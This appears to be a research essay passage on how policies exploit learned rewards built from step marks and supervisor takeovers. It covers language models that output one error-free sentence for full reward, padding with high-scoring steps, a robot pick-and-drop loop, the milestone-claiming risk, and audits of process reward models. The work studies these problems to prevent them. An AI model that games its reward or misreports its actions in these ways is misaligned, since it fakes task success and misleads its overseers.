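No published experiment seems to have compared marks with episode judgements at equal labelling time and measured the resulting hacking. Lightman and colleagues gave both kinds of label to the same solutions, but a network did the labelling, and they didn't train a policy on the results. Nie and colleagues trained policies, but compared their success rather than how much they hacked.

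For *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 robot recordings. Giving progress scores directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results. Marking the boundaries between subtasks and the quality of actions took 1.5 minutes per minute, and reviewers accepted 90%. The study did not compare either kind of marking with a single judgement of the whole episode.

A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same number of hours and the same pool of episodes. At the speeds CH-Wang and colleagues measured for written answers, annotators could compare about 860 pairs in 100 hours without highlighting passages, or 790 with highlighting. Marking would therefore yield slightly fewer comparisons, and the gap would grow on tasks where finding the bad step takes longer. Adding the intermediate supervision that Emadi defines, with a label at every $k$th step, could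 show whether a few marks per episode are enough.

The researchers would train one reward model on each set of labels, then train policies with each model. At regular intervals, experts who didn't know which reward a policy had trained on would check its episodes, including those with good results. The researchers would measure how far the learned reward had risen, how good the behaviour actually was, and how many results that looked good were reached by bad means. Training another policy on the same marks one step at a time, as in MONA, would show how much hacking comes from accepting penalties in exchange for later gains.

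## How can a policy exploit a reward learned from marks?

A policy can exploit a reward learned from marks by producing nothing an annotator would object to, by earning the same positive mark repeatedly, or by adding steps that each score well. Checking the final result as well makes all three harder, but only when the check distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

### Avoiding anything an annotator could mark

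A first-error label penalises a step for being wrong but not for being useless, so the safest solution makes no claims at all.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, using only the score from a process reward model as the reward. One of the reward models they used was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step. They took its lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. This reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

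That sentence contains no error, so a high score is correct by the reward model's standard. An honest attempt at a hard problem usually contains at least one doubtful step, which lowers the minimum. The reward model also seems more sensitive to contradictions than to irrelevance. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question so that they no longer matched the solution, the average score fell by 0.85. When they deleted the question, it fell by only 0.07.

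The second reward model, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so a solution must look promising to score well. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved.

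These experiments were unusually favourable to hacking. The policy was small and could almost never solve the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and it got no reward for a right answer. Gadetsky and colleagues did raise accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks by training on step scores alone, although their run with a reward model trained on human labels eventually collapsed. The labels behind the Qwen reward model came from rollouts and a language model, not from people. More accurate first-error labels still wouldn't prevent the hacking, because the opening sentence contains no errors.

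### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A robot that learns only to avoid takeovers can also succeed by doing nothing useful. Pronovost and colleagues explain this geometrically. For each policy, they calculate how often it visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies with the lowest rate form a face of the polytope, which can be a single corner, an edge or something larger.

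Suppose a spacecraft can only crash, hover or land. If the supervisor intervenes only to prevent crashes, any policy that never crashes avoids takeovers, whether it hovers, lands or does some of each, so the marks give no reason to prefer landing. If the supervisor also intervenes when the spacecraft hovers, only a policy that always lands avoids takeovers.

Pronovost and colleagues tested this in the Lunar Lander simulation, with a program that stopped the spacecraft only when it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF, which teaches it only to avoid the stops, stayed away from the ground. The policy trained with RIFT, which also penalises departures from the starting policy, learned to land.

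When the penalty is very small, RIFT produces the takeover-free policy closest to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy crashes 30% of the time, hovers 20% and lands 50%. RIFT removes the crashes and keeps the ratio of hovering to landing, so the new policy lands 71% of the time. RLIF's algorithm includes a small bonus for random behaviour, so its policy would hover and land equally often. RIFT's advantage therefore comes entirely from the fact that the starting policy lands more often than it hovers.

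A policy that stays close to the starting policy can still behave in new ways. When the stopping rule also covered states that the simulated expert normally passed through, RIFT found ways to complete the task that neither the expert nor the starting policy had used. But Pronovost and colleagues prove that if at least two takeover-free policies behave differently, any rule for choosing among them will pick the wrong one for some goal. The supervisor can reduce this ambiguity by intervening when the robot wastes time as well as when it is in danger.

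### Earning the same mark repeatedly

Positive marks encourage a policy to repeat whatever earned them. Suppose annotators give +1 whenever a robot picks up an object and −1 when it drops one, but miss one drop in five. The reward model learns an average penalty of 0.8 for a drop, so picking the object up and dropping it again earns 0.2. If delivering the object earns 1, picking it up and delivering it promptly earns 2. A robot with time to pick up and drop the object 50 times can earn 10 without delivering anything.

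Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had this problem with a hand-written reward. Their simulated cyclist had to balance while riding to a distant goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. It gained reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

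Rewarding the change in distance to the goal would have given every full circle a total reward of zero. DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rewards changes in utility, so the pick-up loop likewise earns nothing overall, as long as the utility returns to its earlier value after the drop.

However, DeepMind's utility depends on everything that has happened in the episode, so it can differ between an object the robot has never touched and one it has picked up and dropped. The table shows what could happen if it does differ.

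| Moment | Utility based on the current state | Utility based on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pick-up | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the object | 1 | 1 |
| After the drop | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total reward for the loop | 0 | 0.2 |

Missed marks could produce a utility like the one in the last column. Suppose a training pair has one time before the pick-up and one after the drop. If the rater marked both events, training leaves the pair out. If the rater missed the drop, the only mark between the two times is positive, so training raises the later utility above the earlier one. Pairs that span the whole loop therefore either have no effect or make the loop increase utility. A model whose only input is the current state can't learn to give the two times different utilities, because the object is on the floor both times.

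The method could fail this way, but there is no sign that it often did. The trained agent did well in live sessions, and it was also trained to imitate people, who don't normally pick things up and drop them for no reason. It is also unclear whether a network would raise the utility again on the second and third loops.

Basing the utility only on the current state would prevent the loop, but the reward model would lack the memory it needs to handle late marks. To keep the memory, a designer could add training pairs that give the object the same utility before the pick-up and after the drop, or reward each pick-up only once.

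### Adding up step scores

For a language model, adding steps to a solution can have the same effect as picking up an object again. If every acceptable step has a positive score and the reward is the sum of these scores, a longer solution earns more even if the extra steps contribute nothing.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that added step scores to a reward for correct answers. The policies changed the length of their solutions and the number of steps, and added steps that didn't improve accuracy. They ended up less accurate than policies trained with only the reward for correct answers. The reward for correct answers was present throughout, so adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent padding.

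*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a more extreme case. With summed scores, the policy learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The proposed remedy, called PURE, replaces the sum of future scores with the minimum. In a solution with $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n),$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Without discounting, the summed returns are 2.8, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9, so the first step gets the most credit even though the solution goes wrong two steps later. With the minimum, the returns are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. In one real training example, the minimum rule made every step of a flawed solution less likely and reduced the probability of the first incorrect step the most.

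The rule discourages padding, because adding a step can never raise the minimum, but it also favours saying less, because removing a step can never lower it. Tiwari and colleagues used this rule in the run that ended with a single empty sentence.

The next table compares an honest attempt whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the same attempt with five added padding steps that each score 0.98, and an opening sentence that scores 1.

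| Rule | Honest attempt | With padding | Opening sentence only | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.20 | 9.10 | 1.00 | Padding |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Opening sentence |
| Product | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.00 | Opening sentence |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Opening sentence |

None of these rules gives the honest attempt the highest score. The scores measure whether each step is acceptable but not whether the solution makes progress, and combining them differently can't add that information.

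DeepSeek abandoned process reward models early in the development of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, the first version, with rules that checked the answer and its format.

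"Inevitably" is too strong for a finding from one project, and later methods have used step scores successfully. Reward hacking also happens with other learned rewards. The *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) report describes a policy that exploited a model scoring how helpful responses were, and became worse at complex reasoning as a result. The case for checking answers with a program is therefore stronger than the case for replacing step scores with another learned reward.

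### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Combining marks with outcomes is the main way to stop a policy from earning reward without doing the task. An empty sentence then fails the answer check, and a spacecraft that never lands fails the mission. Keeping this protection while still learning from the marks is difficult.

*VeriGate* switches between two training signals. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only the results of that check. If all are wrong, comparing them gives no signal, so training uses the step scores from a process reward model.

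The method was tested by training small Qwen models on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Reward during training | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores, with the switch | 26.7% | Not reported |
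| VeriGate without the switch | 21.7% | Not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Step scores alone badly damaged the smaller policy, and the switch repaired it, which is good evidence for giving the answer check priority. The evidence that step scores help is weaker. VeriGate's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, and correspond to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Over two-thirds of the smaller policy's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, an improved training method that also rewards only correct answers, reached 26.6%, just 1.2 points below VeriGate.

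A separate test on hard problems measured hacking more directly. It compared VeriGate with training on the product of step scores, using a second reward model that neither policy had trained on.

| Method | Score from the training reward model | Score from the second reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

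The first policy raised the score it trained on without scoring well on a second reward model, Math-Shepherd, which is a clear sign of reward hacking. VeriGate scored higher on Math-Shepherd but solved no more problems than the first policy. Math-Shepherd is poor at locating errors, so VeriGate's higher score is only modest evidence of better reasoning.

The switch also uses the step scores where they are least reliable. On the MATH training problems, the smaller policy initially got every answer wrong for 45.6% of problems, so the switch used the reward model's scores almost half the time. *VeriGate* shows that these scores match correctness less well on harder benchmarks.

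VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, then compares that credit with the average for the problem. Suppose two wrong solutions have three and six steps, and every step scores 0.8. The average credit is 2.4. The first three steps of the longer solution get 4.8, 4.0 and 3.2, so training makes them more likely. The steps of the shorter solution get 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, so none of them become more likely. The method can therefore still favour longer solutions when every answer is wrong, although this stops once the policy starts to solve the problem.

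### Rewarding milestones

Another way to combine marks with outcomes is to reward only a few milestones that led to success before. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. A language model extracts milestones, such as clicking the search button, from a successful episode and updates them when the agent finds a better route. A program compares the description of each action with the current milestone. It moves on to the next one only after a match, so repeating an action doesn't earn the same reward twice.

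In successful episodes, the bonus goes only to the steps that reach a milestone. In failed episodes, every step also gets a reward equal to the share of milestones reached. A failed episode that reaches three of five milestones therefore gets 0.6 per step before weighting, whereas an outcome reward would treat it like an episode that reached none. The weight of the milestones shrinks during training, so the outcome gradually counts for more.

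AndroidWorld is a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, and MobileMiniWob++ has a different set. The results below are success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent.

| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| Adaptive milestones | 44.0% | 61.1% |

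The human milestones averaged 52.2%, almost as high as the adaptive ones at 52.6%. This suggests that people could mark useful checkpoints once per task instead of marking every episode. On AndroidWorld's hard tasks, adaptive milestones reached 19.0%, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 9.5% for the outcome reward. These percentages are consistent with 4, 3 and 2 successes on 21 tasks, so adaptive milestones beat the original model by one task and the outcome reward by two.

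The results show that milestones can help an agent succeed, but a success rate doesn't measure how much reward the agent earned in failed episodes by reaching milestones and going no further. If the agent writes the descriptions being compared, it could also exploit the comparison by claiming to have clicked the search button without doing so. Catching this would require a separate check of the screen.

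### What an audit of the reward model can certify

Testing a reward model before training a policy on it can reveal some exploits. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that turn a correct solution into a wrong one while raising its score. They sorted the edits into 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five strengths, and kept the most successful edit in each.

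With the average step score as the reward, they found 44 such edits for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on grade-school problems, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. The edits changed the final answer and then added plausible checking steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

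Adding five steps that average 0.98 to five that average 0.7 raises the overall average to 0.84. With the minimum as the reward, Shihab and Afrin found only one successful edit. On harder problems they found 19, but the largest gain was 0.020.

They then trained the reward model to give the successful edits lower scores, and attacked it again on problems not used in this training. The share of problems with a successful edit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still up to about two-thirds of the original. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked just as well as training on those from the organised search, so the search was useful for describing the weaknesses rather than for repairing them.

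An audit like this can limit the average remaining weakness, if the auditor can establish a true upper limit for each repaired cell. Suppose 24 of the 25 cells have no exploit worth more than 0.02, and nothing is known about the last cell, where an exploit could be worth up to 1. The average over cells of the worst exploit is then at most

$$0.96 \times 0.02 + 0.04 \times 1 \approx 0.06.$$

The worst exploit overall could still be worth 1, and Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells covered can't guarantee a lower maximum. In an artificial test with 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left a weakness 62% as large as the original maximum. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, so a policy may need only one remaining exploit.

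A worst-case guarantee needs to cover the attacks between the tested ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gain among the tested attacks after repair, $r$ the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and $L$ a limit on how fast the gain can change with distance. Then no attack can gain more than

$$\varepsilon + L r.$$

Nobody has a reliable value for $L$ or $r$ for written solutions. When Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates, the result was 0.48, above the 0.294 they had observed, and it stayed there until they had tested all 25 cells. Even testing every cell would not give a real guarantee, because two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning.

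Audits can miss serious exploits. Tiwari and colleagues tried to raise the scores of flawed solutions by inserting specially chosen words. This worked on the small Skywork model, where 100 inserted tokens raised the average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. It failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the minimum rule, a combination that also allowed only one successful edit in Shihab and Afrin's main test. Yet the same combination gave full reward to a policy with 0% accuracy. Both audits changed complete solutions, so neither tested what would happen if the policy stopped after its first sentence.
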